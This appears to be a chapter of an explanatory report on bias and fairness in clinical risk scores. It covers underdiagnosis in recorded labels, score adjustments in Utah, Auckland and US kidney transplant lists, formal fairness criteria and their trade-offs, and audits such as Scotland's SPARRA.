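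The assumption that clinicians miss cases at random has fit the data poorly where researchers could test it. *The Label Is Not the Disease* uses blood samples that UK Biobank took from everyone who enrolled, whether or not a doctor saw a need. Among people whose blood sugar was in the diabetic range, the researchers used information such as age and use of health care to predict who already had a record of diabetes. In the tenth of people with the lowest predicted chance, 20% had a record, compared with 98% in the highest tenth.

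Disadvantaged groups were sometimes more likely to have their illness recorded. Among people with untreated, unrecorded anaemia, the share who had a diagnosis or treatment on record within five years was 11 percentage points higher in the most deprived fifth of areas than in the least deprived, and 14 points higher in non-white than in white participants. Differences in how low their blood counts were did not explain these gaps. Diabetes, by contrast, was recognised more slowly in non-white participants after adjustment for other characteristics. A developer who assumes that one group is underdiagnosed for every condition could therefore correct some scores in the wrong direction.

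In the same study, researchers trained some models on recorded diagnoses and others on the blood results, which measure the disease itself. They then used each model to choose a tenth of undiagnosed people to test. The best-performing type of model found 23% to 29% fewer people with results in the disease range when trained on recorded diagnoses than when trained on the blood results.

In *Detecting Uncoded Self-Harm in Veterans' Electronic Health Records*, Kumar, Viszolay and colleagues (2026) sort the recorded cases into subtypes and assume only that cases go missing at random within each subtype, since a hospital may be more likely to code some forms of self-harm than others. Of 1,329,120 US veterans, 1.85% had a diagnosis code for self-harm, but the method estimated that 10.46% had harmed themselves.

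The researchers then read the notes of 97 veterans without a code, one from each percentage point of predicted probability between 1% and 97%. Those predictions add up to about 48 cases, but the reviewers found 39. Scaling the predictions to match the reviewers' count lowered the overall estimate to 7.91%, still more than four times the coded rate. The reviewers could only find self-harm that a clinician had written down, so the corrected figure also misses veterans who never told anyone.

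## Changing cut-offs or adding points after the score is computed

A health service can also keep a score's predictions the same and change how it uses them. It can lower the cut-off for an underserved group, reserve places for that group, or add points to its members' scores before ranking everyone. Each patient's original prediction, such as a 12% risk, stays on file.

Changing a cut-off or adding points is quick because staff need only a spreadsheet and the data they already have. It also shows the priority each group receives as an explicit number, which helps explain why several of these rules drew news coverage and lawsuits.

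### How two points reorder a list

Suppose a clinic has three places and five patients. Patients D and E live in an area with few doctors, so the clinic gives each of them two extra points.

| Patient | Original score | Extra points | New score | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 7 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 6.5 | 2 | 8.5 | 4 | 2 |
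| E | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

D gets a place and C loses one. E receives the same two points but is still last, because points only change the outcome for people fairly close to the cut-off.

With a fixed cut-off, adding k points to a group's scores is the same as lowering that group's cut-off by k. If S is the original score and c the cut-off, then S + k ≥ c exactly when S ≥ c − k. If the clinic accepted everyone with a score of 7 or more, it would take D as well as A, B and C, and nobody would lose a place.

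Reserving places guarantees that a set number of people from a group get in but, unlike adding points, doesn't limit how far any of them can move up. If the clinic kept two of its three places for people from the underserved area, D and E would both get in, and B would lose a place to someone with half B's score.

Adding two points corrects an error in the score if people in D's area usually turn out to be as ill as people elsewhere who score two points higher. If they are no more ill than people elsewhere with the same score, the points put them ahead of sicker people, and the clinic needs another justification, such as making up for past neglect.

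### Seeing who is flagged at each cut-off

*Designing Equitable Health Care Outreach Programs From Machine Learning Patient Risk Scores* (2023) introduces charts that show care teams how each possible cut-off would affect equity. A simple version for 1,000 patients, 200 of them rural, might look like this:

| Cut-off | Patients flagged | Rural patients flagged | Rural share of flagged patients |
|---|---|---|---|
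| 30% risk | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| 20% risk | 120 | 18 | 15% |
| 10% risk | 300 | 60 | 20% |

At a cut-off of 20%, rural patients are under-represented. Lowering it to 10% for everyone would fix that, but the team would have 180 more patients to contact. Lowering it only for rural patients would add just 42, but the team would then treat people with the same risk differently. According to the paper, commonly proposed ways of improving equity may not survive legal scrutiny, which is a reason to look for a single cut-off that works well enough.

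A chart of who is flagged may not show who is missed, so it helps to report sensitivity for each group as well. *Predicting control of cardiovascular disease risk factors in South Asia* does this for a model that predicts which patients will fail to meet their treatment goals. For blood pressure, the model's sensitivity among women was about 60% of its sensitivity among men. Its sensitivity among patients with no more than primary education was less than half that among patients with secondary education. These gaps appeared whether the cut-off was a level of risk or a share of patients, so switching between the two would not have closed them.

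*External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* found that a model for predicting missed appointments was modestly useful only at cut-offs between 20% and 30%. It warns that the choice of cut-off could cause patients in some racial and ethnic groups to miss out on outreach.

### COVID-19 treatments in Utah and New York

In 2021 Utah could not give monoclonal antibodies, infusions that help keep people newly infected with Covid-19 out of hospital, to everyone who was eligible under federal rules. The Utah Crisis Standards of Care Workgroup's *Utah Crisis Standards of Care Monoclonal Antibody Allocation Guidelines* (2021) rationed them with a points score. Patients got half a point per decade of age, one point for being male, two each for diabetes and obesity, and one each for conditions such as high blood pressure. They also got two points if they were Hispanic or any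 race other than White, the same as for being 40 years older.

From June 2021, unvaccinated patients needed at least 5 points to qualify. A 45-year-old White woman with high blood pressure had 3.5 points and did not qualify, but a Hispanic woman of the same age with the same condition had 5.5 and did.

The workgroup justified the points partly as prediction and partly as fairness. It said that people from communities of colour were more likely to need hospital care even after adjustment for age and other illnesses, and it listed poor access to health care among the likely causes. It also noted that the federal authorisation for the drugs allowed doctors to consider race. The scoring rules lend some support to the access argument, because conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure counted only if a physician had diagnosed them. A patient with undiagnosed diabetes missed out on two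 points. The points for race could make up for that, but White patients did not receive them.

Two points was probably too many if the aim was only to predict risk. In a September 2021 email published by the Washington Free Beacon (2022), a conservative news site, people involved in the score wrote that patients of colour were 35% to 50% more likely to be hospitalised after adjustment for age, sex, symptoms, chronic illness and geography. The guideline's accuracy figures imply that about 4% of people scoring from 5 to just under 6 were hospitalised, compared with roughly 10% of those scoring from 7 to just under 8. One extra point was typically associated with about 40% higher risk, so adding one point would have fitted the state's own estimate better. This comparison is rough because the two analyses covered different patients, but it suggests that about half of the adjustment corrected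 an underestimate of risk and the rest gave patients of colour extra priority.

The guideline shows what share of patients each cut-off would flag, from 73% at 3 points to 13% at 8. It does not break these shares down by race or count the patients who qualified because of the two points.

In January 2022, when the Omicron variant had made most of the antibody drugs useless and supplies were very short, the television host Tucker Carlson attacked the policy, and America First Legal, a conservative group, threatened to sue. A state spokesman replied that nobody qualified automatically because of race, according to *Utah health officials say review of COVID treatment scoring*. That was true, but two points could still decide whether someone near the cut-off qualified. The Salt Lake Tribune (2022) noted that neither Carlson nor the group had objected to the extra point for men.

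Utah removed both adjustments later that month. The health department cited "extremely limited supplies" of some treatments, and its spokesman also told the Tribune that points for race or gender raised legal concerns. The Utah Crisis Standards of Care Workgroup's *Utah Crisis Standards of Care Scarce COVID Therapeutics Allocation Guidelines* (2022) removed the points but reported that new data on more than 188,000 people again showed a higher risk of hospitalisation in certain racial and ethnic groups.

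The state changed the cut-offs as well. While race still counted, Gephardt Daily's *'Extreme scarcity' of COVID-19 treatments in Utah leads to new risk assessment* reported a cut-off of 7.5 for unvaccinated patients, and the new rule set it at 6. Most White women therefore found it 1.5 points easier to qualify than before, and White men 0.5 points easier. For women who were Hispanic or not White it became 0.5 points harder, and for men in those groups 1.5 points harder. (These figures leave out people affected by separate changes to the rules on age, pregnancy, cancer and weakened immunity.)

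Minnesota also dropped race from its rules that month, as the Star Tribune's *Minnesota removes race as factor in rationing COVID-19 antibody treatment* (2022) reported. New York, which used no points, still counted being non-White or Hispanic as a risk factor, and its health department said there had been "no change to the guidance", according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Minnesota Backtracks on Racial Rationing of COVID Drugs*. The article criticized New York for not counting poverty or geography in the same way.

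In *Roberts v. Bassett*, two New York residents challenged the rule. Federal courts dismissed the case without deciding whether the rule was lawful, because the men had not shown that it had harmed them. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. New York does not appear to have published how many patients' treatment depended on the rule.

### Auckland's equity adjustor

Auckland's main public hospital service used points to decide when to call patients for planned surgery. Māori and Pacific patients had been waiting longer than others, and the gaps grew during the pandemic.

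The hospital had already tried two simpler rules in 2020. One added 30 days to the recorded waiting time of Māori and Pacific patients in the heart service. The other moved Māori and Pacific patients from the lowest clinical priority group, P4, up to P3. *Proposed pro-equity prioritisation model for planned care* (Vykopal, 2022) describes problems with both. The extra days did little for patients in the lowest group, because new and more urgent patients kept taking the available slots. Moving patients up a group let long-waiting P4 patients overtake the Māori and Pacific patients already in P3.

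The urology service then tried giving patients points for each day they waited, with Māori and Pacific patients earning them faster. Health New Zealand's *Equity Adjusted Risk Score* (2021) sets out the rule:

| Clinical priority | Points start on | Points per day (standard → adjusted) | Days to reach 60 points (standard → adjusted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 (most urgent) | Day 1 | 4 → 5 | 15 → 12 |
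| P2 | Day 20 | 3 → 4 | 39 → 34 |
| P3 | Day 50 | 2 → 3 | 79 → 69 |
| P4 (least urgent) | Day 100 | 1 → 2 | 159 → 129 |

At 60 points, the adjustment was equivalent to three days of waiting for a P1 patient and 30 days for a P4 patient, and it grew with time waited. A Māori or Pacific patient in P4 reached 82 points after 140 days, while other P4 patients took 181 days.

The early results were unconvincing. In May 2020, P4 patients on the urology list had been waiting an average of 103 days if they were Māori, 104 if they were Pacific and 100 otherwise. By February 2021, the averages were 122, 118 and 119 days. Vykopal points out that an average can look fair even when patients who can easily get to hospital are seen sooner and those with no transport or childcare keep waiting. Staff also often booked patients in a different order from the list.

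The hospital extended the tool to all its planned surgery in October 2022. An independent panel described this later version in Health New Zealand's *Evaluation of two tools used for waitlist prioritisation for planned care* (2024). Most Māori patients outside the top priority group started with more points than Pacific patients, who started with more than everyone else. The tool also gave 20 points to people living outside the city and up to 0.18 points a day to people living in deprived areas. These two adjustments made very little difference over a year. Ethnicity made more difference than any other factor except the faster build-up of points after a long wait.

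A 2023 newspaper story about surgeons upset by the policy made it a national political issue. Officials replied that ethnicity was only one of five factors, according to the NZ Herald. The National and ACT parties, then in opposition, promised to remove it. National's health spokesperson, Shane Reti, argued that decisions about surgical waiting lists "should only be based on health need" (RNZ, *Health NZ drops tool that factored in ethnicity for waitlists*, 2024).

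The tool's supporters replied that clinical priority still came first. In a letter, Health New Zealand (2023), which runs the public hospitals, said the tool ordered patients within each clinical category and that cancer treatment was exempt. But the scores could still put a patient ahead of someone in a more urgent category. Under the December 2023 urology settings, a Māori patient in P3 would overtake a P1 patient who was neither Māori nor Pacific once both had waited 145 to 160 days. The panel noted that most P1 patients would have had a booking by then, and staff could override the list.

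The Royal Australasian College of Surgeons' *College of Surgeons supports adding an equity lens to patient prioritisation* (2023) quotes a surgeon who said the tool was "not a zero-sum game" because better targeting improves health across the population. That may be true of overall health, but in a queue for a fixed number of operations, moving one patient up makes another wait longer.

Critics also asked why the tool needed ethnicity when it already included deprivation and rurality. Health New Zealand replied in its letter that even in the least deprived areas, life expectancy is more than six years lower for Māori than for people who are neither Māori nor Pacific. This shows that deprivation doesn't explain the whole gap in health, but the points were supposed to correct Māori patients' longer waits for surgery, which life expectancy doesn't measure.

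The panel could not determine whether the tool worked. About 33,500 people were on the Auckland treatment list in October 2023, but nobody had recorded how many moved up or down, and other measures to shorten waits had started around the same time. The panel found no evidence of harm, but it had no data with which to measure it. It considered such tools legally and ethically justifiable, but criticised the developers for choosing the points by judgement and trial and error.

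The panel suggested instead using waiting-list records to estimate how much longer each group waits than others with the same clinical priority, then setting the points to match. This would tie the adjustment to a measured delay, but the panel acknowledged that it would still miss any unfairness in how doctors assign clinical priority.

The panel recommended keeping the tools in use, with conditions, while developers improved them. Health New Zealand rejected that one recommendation, saying the waiting-list system needed a "fundamental relook", and Auckland stopped using its tool in 2024. Reti, who was health minister by then, supported the decision.

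The adjustor does not appear to have returned by late 2026, though the argument about ethnicity continues. In August, *Diabetes Expert Says Prioritised Māori Access Still the Best Way* (Tukaki, 2026) reported that a Māori health expert opposed removing ethnicity from the access rules for diabetes medicines. In *Māori and Pacific doctors more likely to work with underserved communities* (2026), the Royal Australasian College of Surgeons asks political parties to direct resources to unmet need for surgery but does not mention the adjustor.

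Waits have shortened in at least part of the region. The New Zealand Government's *Health targets* (2026) reports that in Counties Manukau, in south Auckland, the share of patients meeting the four-month target for planned treatment rose by 9.8 percentage points in a year to 74.7%. That figure covers all patients, so it doesn't show whether the gaps between ethnic groups have narrowed.

### Points for deprivation in southern New Zealand and England

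Hospitals in the far south of New Zealand introduced their own tool in May 2023. It gave one point to Māori and Pacific patients and up to three for living in a deprived area. Emergency visits could add up to two points, and rural patients without any such visits got a small allowance instead. Points for waiting built up slowly:

points for waiting = 0.4 × (days waited ÷ target days).

The target wait for routine surgery was 112 days, so a routine patient had to wait 280 days to earn one point. Being Māori or Pacific therefore added as much to the score as 280 days of waiting, and living in one of the most deprived areas added as much as 840 days. The developers had intended waiting time to make up 40% of the score, but for many routine patients it added less than the deprivation of the area where they lived, even after a year.

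The developers told the panel that the number of Māori and Pacific people among the 700 patients at the top of the list rose two- to threefold. This is the closest figure in either New Zealand case to a count of people whose status changed, but it comes from a test of the tool, not from actual operations. Staff could choose whether to use the ranking, and the panel could say only that it might have affected 1,144 patients. The region stopped using the tool in November 2023.

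English hospitals have also started to consider deprivation. In 2021 the National Health Service told them to analyse their waiting lists by deprivation and ethnicity. University Hospitals Coventry and Warwickshire built a tool called HEARTT, which combines clinical information with social factors, including deprivation, to help staff decide whom to treat first. The hospital group does not appear to have published how many patients moved up or down as a result.

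Using deprivation avoids some objections to using ethnicity, but the New Zealand and English indexes score areas rather than people. Vykopal warned that this could miss poor patients in social housing in Auckland's wealthy suburbs. Such mistakes matter more when a tool gives more points for deprivation.

### Returning lost waiting time to kidney patients

Thousands of Black patients on the US kidney transplant list have also received extra waiting time, in their case because older equations overestimated their kidney function. These equations multiplied the estimate for Black patients by about 1.16 or 1.21. Adults can start to build up waiting time when they begin dialysis or when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below, so an inflated estimate could delay their start.

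Suppose a Black patient's estimated kidney function would be 18 without the adjustment. Multiplying by 1.16 raises it to 20.9, which is above the cut-off of 20, so the patient can't start building up waiting time. The adjusted estimate does not reach 20 until the unadjusted one has fallen to about 17.2. If kidney function falls by three units a year, the drop from 20 to 17.2 takes about 11 months, and the patient loses that much waiting time.

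The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules for the list, banned the race-based equations in 2022. From January 2023 it gave hospitals a year to find Black patients on their lists who would have qualified earlier without the adjustment, and to apply for earlier start dates for them. By mid-March 2024 more than 14,300 patients had gained waiting time, two years on average, according to the United Network for Organ Sharing, which ran the list. The ranking gives one point for each year of waiting, so the average correction added about two points.

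That is a large change in a queue for a scarce organ, and other patients moved down as a result. But unlike under the rules in Utah and Auckland, the hospital calculates each patient's correction from their own test results. A Black patient whose results show no delay gets no added time, and nobody gets back more time than they lost because of the equation. The justification depends only on whether the equation delayed that patient, not on whether Black patients as a group are sicker or poorer.

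Some patients thought the remedy came too late. In April 2023 Anthony Randall, a Black man who had spent more than five years on the list, sued the United Network for Organ Sharing and his hospital over the time he had lost.

The correction also depends on old records. A patient who saw a kidney specialist regularly will have a dated test showing when they should have qualified. Someone who could not afford to see a doctor until their kidneys failed may have no earlier test, in which case the hospital cannot prove that they lost time.

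## How fairness criteria judge a change in who is flagged

Giving kidney patients back their lost waiting time was fairly easy to defend because each patient's own test results showed the delay. Most corrections lack such evidence. They move some patients up the list and others down, and a health service needs a standard for judging whether the new list is fairer. Researchers have proposed many such standards, known as fairness criteria. Most compare how a score performs in two groups, such as patients with good and poor access to care, and a score can pass one criterion and fail another.

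### Five criteria

As before, Y is need and Y′ is recorded need. Here both are yes-or-no, so Y = 1 means a patient is in need and Y′ = 1 means the need is on record. S is the score, D = 1 means the score flags the patient, and A and B are the two groups.

Under equal flagging rates, also known as demographic parity, the score must flag the same share of each group:

P(D = 1 | A) = P(D = 1 | B).

A correction passes if it brings the two shares together, regardless of which extra patients it flags. The formula doesn't include outcomes, which appeals to people who think recorded outcomes reflect past injustice. Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, link this type of criterion to the view that gaps between groups come from systemic inequality and need correcting. They measure it with the 80% rule from US employment guidelines, under which the lower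 rate should be at least 80% of the higher one. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, object that if one group is sicker, equal rates take care away from the people in the worst condition.

Equal sensitivity, or equal opportunity, requires the score to find the same share of the patients in need in each group:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, B).

A correction can pass this criterion no matter how many false alarms it causes, so the criterion suits services for which a missed patient is much worse than an unnecessary phone call. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, choose it for scores that predict hospital readmission. They argue that missing patients in an underserved group denies them the help meant to close the gap, whereas a false alarm only wastes resources.

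Equalised odds adds a second condition, that the false positive rates must also match:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, B).

Work on clinical prediction most often defines fairness as equal sensitivity or equalised odds, according to *The ethics of data mining in healthcare*, which calls the choice of measure a policy choice. *Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* (2018) was an early attempt to give a heart-risk score similar error rates across groups, using the records of more than 250,000 patients. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* reports that, among people who went on to have the outcome, the method cut the average gap between men's and women's scores by almost two-thirds but had a negligible effect on the gap between racial groups. Wang and colleagues also prefer criteria of this type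 when care is scarce, because people with similar needs should have a similar chance of a place whatever their group.

Calibration within groups means that a predicted risk of 20% has to mean 20% in both groups:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, B) = s.

Doctors whose guidelines set a fixed risk threshold have an obvious reason to want this criterion met. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* adds that it captures accuracy across the whole range of risk, not just at one cut-off. The criterion favours adding race or access as an input where that makes predictions more accurate, but it does not support extra points that raise a group's scores above its actual risk.

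The last criterion is equal need at equal score, the standard that Obermeyer and colleagues used:

E[Y | S = s, A] = E[Y | S = s, B].

Here Y can also be an amount, such as a number of illnesses. This test is similar to calibration, except that the score doesn't have to be a probability and the outcome has to be need, even if the developers trained the score on something else. The cost-based algorithm failed this test, which gives a developer a reason to change the target.

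*A machine learning framework supporting prospective clinical decisions applied to risk prediction* cites the study by Obermeyer and colleagues as a precedent for judging an oncology score by its calibration, and compares predicted with actual emergency department visits in each group. But an emergency visit is a use of care, like cost, so this comparison does not test for equal need.

Hardly any audit can observe need directly, so in practice researchers put Y′ in place of Y in all of these formulas.

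### Why one score cannot meet them all

Some of the conflict between the criteria would remain even if everyone's need were known. Suppose a calibrated score has only two levels, 60% and 10%, and a service flags everyone at 60%. Groups A and B have 1,000 patients each, with 20% in need in group A and 30% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients scoring 60% (flagged) | 200 | 400 |
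| In need among them | 120 | 240 |
| Patients scoring 10% (not flagged) | 800 | 600 |
| In need among them | 80 | 60 |
| Sensitivity | 120 of 200 (60%) | 240 of 300 (80%) |
| False positive rate | 80 of 800 (10%) | 160 of 700 (23%) |

The score is calibrated in both groups, so patients with the same score have the same chance of being in need, whichever group they belong to. It fails the other three criteria. It misses patients in need twice as often in group A as in group B, and it flags healthy patients more than twice as often in group B as in group A. Patients in both groups therefore have grounds for complaint, even though every prediction is correct as a probability.

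Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that this conflict is general. They considered three conditions. The score must be calibrated within each group, patients in need must have the same average score in both groups, and the same must hold for patients who are not in need. A score can meet all three only if the groups have the same rate of need or the score predicts perfectly.

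The reason takes only a few lines of algebra. Let p be the rate of need in a group, u the average score among patients in need and v the average among the rest. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to p, so

p·u + (1 − p)·v = p, and therefore v/(1 − u) = p/(1 − p).

If u and v are the same in both groups, p must be the same too, unless the score is perfect (u = 1 and v = 0). In the example, patients in need have an average score of 40% in group A and 50% in group B, while the others average 15% and 21%.

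Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a paper on predicting reoffending that appeared in October 2016, proves a similar result about flags. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flagged people who have the outcome. Then

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity.

In the example, PPV is 60% in both groups, so the middle term is 2/3. The formula gives a false positive rate of 0.25 × 2/3 × 60% = 10% for group A and 0.43 × 2/3 × 80% = 23% for group B. When two groups have the same PPV but different rates of need, sensitivity and the false positive rate cannot both match unless the score produces no false positives or identifies nobody in need.

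A service could force sensitivity and the false positive rate to match across the two groups. One way is to flag all 200 high scorers in group A, 73 of its low scorers picked at random, and only 318 of the 400 high scorers in group B. Sensitivity is then about 64% in both groups, and the false positive rate is about 18%. But 82 people with a 60% chance of being in need lose their flags, and 73 people with a 10% chance gain one. The number of flagged patients who are in need falls from 360 to about 318.

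With equal flagging rates, the service would reach even fewer patients in need. If it flagged 300 patients in each group, again choosing at random among people with the same score, it would reach about 310 patients in need.

In real patients, adding race to the colorectal cancer recurrence score produced the same conflict. It improved calibration for Black patients but widened the gap in false positive rates.

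### When the records hide need

Unequal access creates a different problem, because a score can satisfy several of the criteria when checked against the records and still miss many ill people. Suppose a well-served group and an underserved group each have 1,000 patients, 200 of whom are in need. The records show 180 of the 200 in the well-served group and 120 of the 200 in the underserved group, and a score flags exactly these recorded cases.

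| | Well-served group | Underserved group |
|---|---|---|
| In need | 200 | 200 |
| In need on the records, and flagged | 180 | 120 |
| Sensitivity measured on the records | 100% | 100% |
| Sensitivity measured against need | 90% | 60% |
| In need among patients with no recorded need | 20 of 820 (2.4%) | 80 of 880 (9.1%) |

An auditor who has only the records would find perfect sensitivity in both groups, no false positives and perfect calibration. Perfect prediction is an exception to Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, so the score passes tests that normally conflict. But its sensitivity to actual need is 30 percentage points lower in the underserved group.

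If the auditor used the records, only one of the five criteria, equal flagging rates, would be violated. The score flags 18% of one group and 12% of the other, which also breaks the 80% rule. But the rates would look the same if the underserved group really were healthier, and the auditor couldn't tell from the records whether it was.

Equalising the rates would not do much good either. If the service flagged another 60 underserved patients at random, it would find five or six of the 80 it had missed. Raising true sensitivity to 90% in this way would take 660 extra flags, 600 of them for people who are not in need. Group membership is informative, since an unflagged patient in the underserved group is almost four times as likely to be in need as one in the well-served group. But ten out of eleven unflagged patients in the underserved group are not in need. To find those who are, the service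 has to learn about individual patients, for example by testing their blood or asking them about their health.

This example is deliberately extreme, because the score misses every unrecorded case. If c is the share of a group's cases that reach the records, then

true sensitivity = c × (share of recorded cases flagged) + (1 − c) × (share of unrecorded cases flagged).

If the score is as likely to flag unrecorded cases as recorded ones, an audit estimates sensitivity correctly no matter how many cases are missing. That assumption seems optimistic where access is poor, because missed appointments affect the score's inputs as well as the diagnoses.

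Calibration is more fragile, because a score fitted to the records predicts only c times the true risk, even if cases go missing at random. If c is 90% in the well-served group and 60% in the underserved one, a prediction of 12% means a true risk of about 13% in the first group and 20% in the second. A developer who used those records to recalibrate the score separately for each group would build the underdiagnosis into it.

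### Recalibration against equalised odds for heart risk

US guidelines recommend that doctors and patients consider a statin when the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke is above 7.5%, and a high-intensity statin when it is above 20%. These thresholds come from trials and mark the risk above which the expected benefits outweigh the side effects. If a score is badly calibrated near one of them, patients will start treatment at a higher or lower risk than the guidelines intend.

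In 2022 researchers compared two ways of making a heart-risk score fairer under these guidelines. They used data on 25,619 people aged 40 to 79 from six long-running US studies, grouped as Black women, Black men, other women and other men. The standard score was a single model that included race and sex. The researchers recalibrated it separately for each group and also trained versions with a penalty for unequal false positive rates and unequal shares of missed cases.

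The table shows the actual risk among people whose predicted risk equalled each cut-off, calculated from the calibration errors the researchers reported.

| Score | Actual risk at a predicted 7.5% | Actual risk at a predicted 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.3% | 19.4% |
| Recalibrated by group | 7.6% | 20.0% |
| Trained for equalised odds | 4.2% | 43.6% |

With the equalised-odds score, a patient whose predicted risk was 20% had an actual risk of about 44%, so many people would have started intensive treatment far too late. At the 7.5% cut-off the error went the other way, and people would have considered statins at an actual risk of about 4%. The penalty did reduce the standard deviation of the groups' false positive rates at that cut-off, from 9.4 to 5.4 percentage points. The AUC hardly changed (0.827 to 0.822), so a developer who checked only the AUC would have missed these errors.

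Recalibration nearly doubled the spread between groups in the share of missed cases at the 7.5% cut-off, from 2.0 to 3.8 percentage points. At 20%, it improved calibration overall but made it worse for some groups. Among Black men with a predicted risk of 20%, the actual risk was about 17% before recalibration and about 27% after. The 27% estimate is uncertain, with an interval of 19% to 40%, because few people had such high predicted risks and the recalibration data covered only 2,562 people.

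The researchers recommend that developers of scores for these guidelines put calibration first. The case is convincing for statins because there are enough for everyone who qualifies. The outcome data also came from studies that followed participants for years, so they should depend less on who goes to the doctor than ordinary hospital records do. A care programme with 300 places that ranks people on their insurance claims has neither advantage.

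### What fairness penalties cost

Results from a single heart-risk score might not be typical. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) tested penalties in 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient characteristic. The data covered 198,644 hospital patients at Stanford, about 8.1 million people in a national insurance database and 26,170 intensive care patients in Boston. The outcomes were death, a long stay and readmission within 30 days, and patients were grouped by age, sex, or race and ethnicity.

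Normally, training software looks for the model with the smallest prediction error. Here it minimised

prediction error + λ × unfairness,

where unfairness was the gap between the groups on the chosen criterion and λ set how much that gap counted. For each combination, the researchers tried ten values of λ, from 0.001 to 10, with penalties for unequal predictions overall, among patients who had the outcome, or among patients with and without it separately. These correspond to equal flagging rates, equal sensitivity and equalised odds, but they apply across the whole range of scores and not at one cut-off.

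The penalties usually narrowed the gap they targeted, but in predicting readmission at Stanford, the strongest penalty for unequal sensitivity between men and women left a larger gap than no penalty. With few exceptions, increasing the penalty for either of the two criteria that depend on outcomes made predictions steadily worse in every group, including the groups it was supposed to help. Calibration generally worsened too.

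Penalties for unequal predictions overall had more varied effects, and sometimes did little harm. The standard readmission model at Stanford worked worst for Black patients, with an AUC of 0.66, compared with 0.71 for White patients and 0.78 for Asian patients. In one encouraging result, a penalty of this type raised the AUC for Black patients to 0.69. But the test data were only a tenth of the total and would include about 45 readmissions among Black patients, so an improvement of that size could easily be chance.

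Pfohl and colleagues note that their method may overstate the loss in performance, because treating fairness as a fixed constraint might produce better compromises than trading it off against accuracy. They also measured performance against recorded outcomes, and a readmission is only recorded if the patient comes back. If some ill patients stayed away, a model could predict the records less accurately but patients' actual needs more accurately, or it could predict both less accurately. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that satisfying a group criterion is not enough to promote health equity and may work against it.

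### Scotland's score for emergency admissions

SPARRA (Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission) estimates a person's chance of an emergency hospital admission in the next year. Public Health Scotland calculates it every month for about 80% of the population, using hospital records, prescriptions, age, sex and the deprivation of the area where the person lives. GPs use it to plan preventive care and have had incentives to review patients with scores between 40% and 60%.

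Thoma, Rogers and colleagues (2024), in *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics*, audited the version in use since 2012. They took the scores of 4.3 million people on 1 May 2016 and checked who had an emergency admission or died within a year. To study deprivation, they compared 923,000 people in the most deprived fifth of areas with 803,000 in the least deprived fifth.

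The score was generally well calibrated across groups. The earlier preprint by Thoma and colleagues shows that it also ranked people equally well within the most and least deprived areas, with an AUC of 0.77 in each. People in the most deprived areas tended to have higher scores, even though they were almost four years younger on average.

Error rates differed with deprivation, but the audit defines them in an unusual way. Its false negative rate is the share of unflagged people who were admitted to hospital or died, and its false positive rate is the share of flagged people for whom neither happened. At every cut-off, the false positive rate was higher in the least deprived areas. Unflagged people were more likely to be admitted or die in the most deprived areas, by up to about four percentage points in the preprint's charts.

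This gap can arise even when a score is well calibrated. Suppose the cut-off is 20% and unflagged people have an average score of 9% in deprived areas and 6% in affluent ones. If the scores are right, those are also the percentages who will have an admission. Under the usual definition of sensitivity, the gap would probably be reversed, because a group with higher scores tends to have a larger share of its future admissions above the cut-off, like group B in the first example. So the same score could seem to neglect people in deprived areas or to favour them, depending on which definition of a false negative an auditor picked.

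A score based on medical history could not have predicted some of the missed admissions. Accidents, assaults, self-harm and other external causes were markedly over-represented among people in the most deprived areas who scored below 10% but were still admitted or died.

Thoma and colleagues argue against changing the score to equalise its error rates. They say this would make it worse at predicting admissions, and that equal error rates have "no obvious advantage to population well-being". If the score is well calibrated, a GP should use the same cut-off for everyone, as long as the goal is to find the people most likely to have an emergency admission.

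It is less clear whether an admission indicates the same degree of illness everywhere. Unflagged people on Scotland's islands had fewer admissions and deaths than unflagged people on the mainland, and flagged islanders were more likely than flagged mainlanders to have neither. The gap among unflagged people grew after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and deprivation. Islanders may be healthier than similar people on the mainland, or some who are just as ill may not go to hospital because it is a ferry ride away. Both explanations fit the data, but only the second suggests that islanders need more help. The audit also leaves out the fifth of the population who have no score.

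### Newer ways to audit a score

Many developers do not check for differences between groups. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* cites a review of 20 studies, fewer than a quarter of which reported any fairness measure. Developers who do check usually choose the groups beforehand, so they can miss a problem that affects, for example, older women with long journeys to hospital but not older people or women in general.

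Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, use software to search for the groups. For each patient characteristic, it tests whether predicted and actual outcomes have different distributions. It splits the patients where the distributions differ most, then repeats the search within each part. In simulations with 1,000 patients and no real problem, it reported one about 5% of the time, as intended. It detected a problem in 94% of simulations with large calibration errors. When the errors were small, it identified the characteristics responsible only 6% of the time, so finding no problem at a small clinic would not be very reassuring.

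The researchers then tried it on six models that predicted death within 30 days, using data on 30,510 heart attack patients from a trial in the early 1990s. The models looked similar overall, with AUCs between 0.78 and 0.82, but one of the most detailed models substantially underpredicted deaths in a group of 5,013 patients who lived outside the United States, had no earlier cardiovascular disease and had waited longer for relief. It overpredicted deaths in a group of 5,993 US patients.

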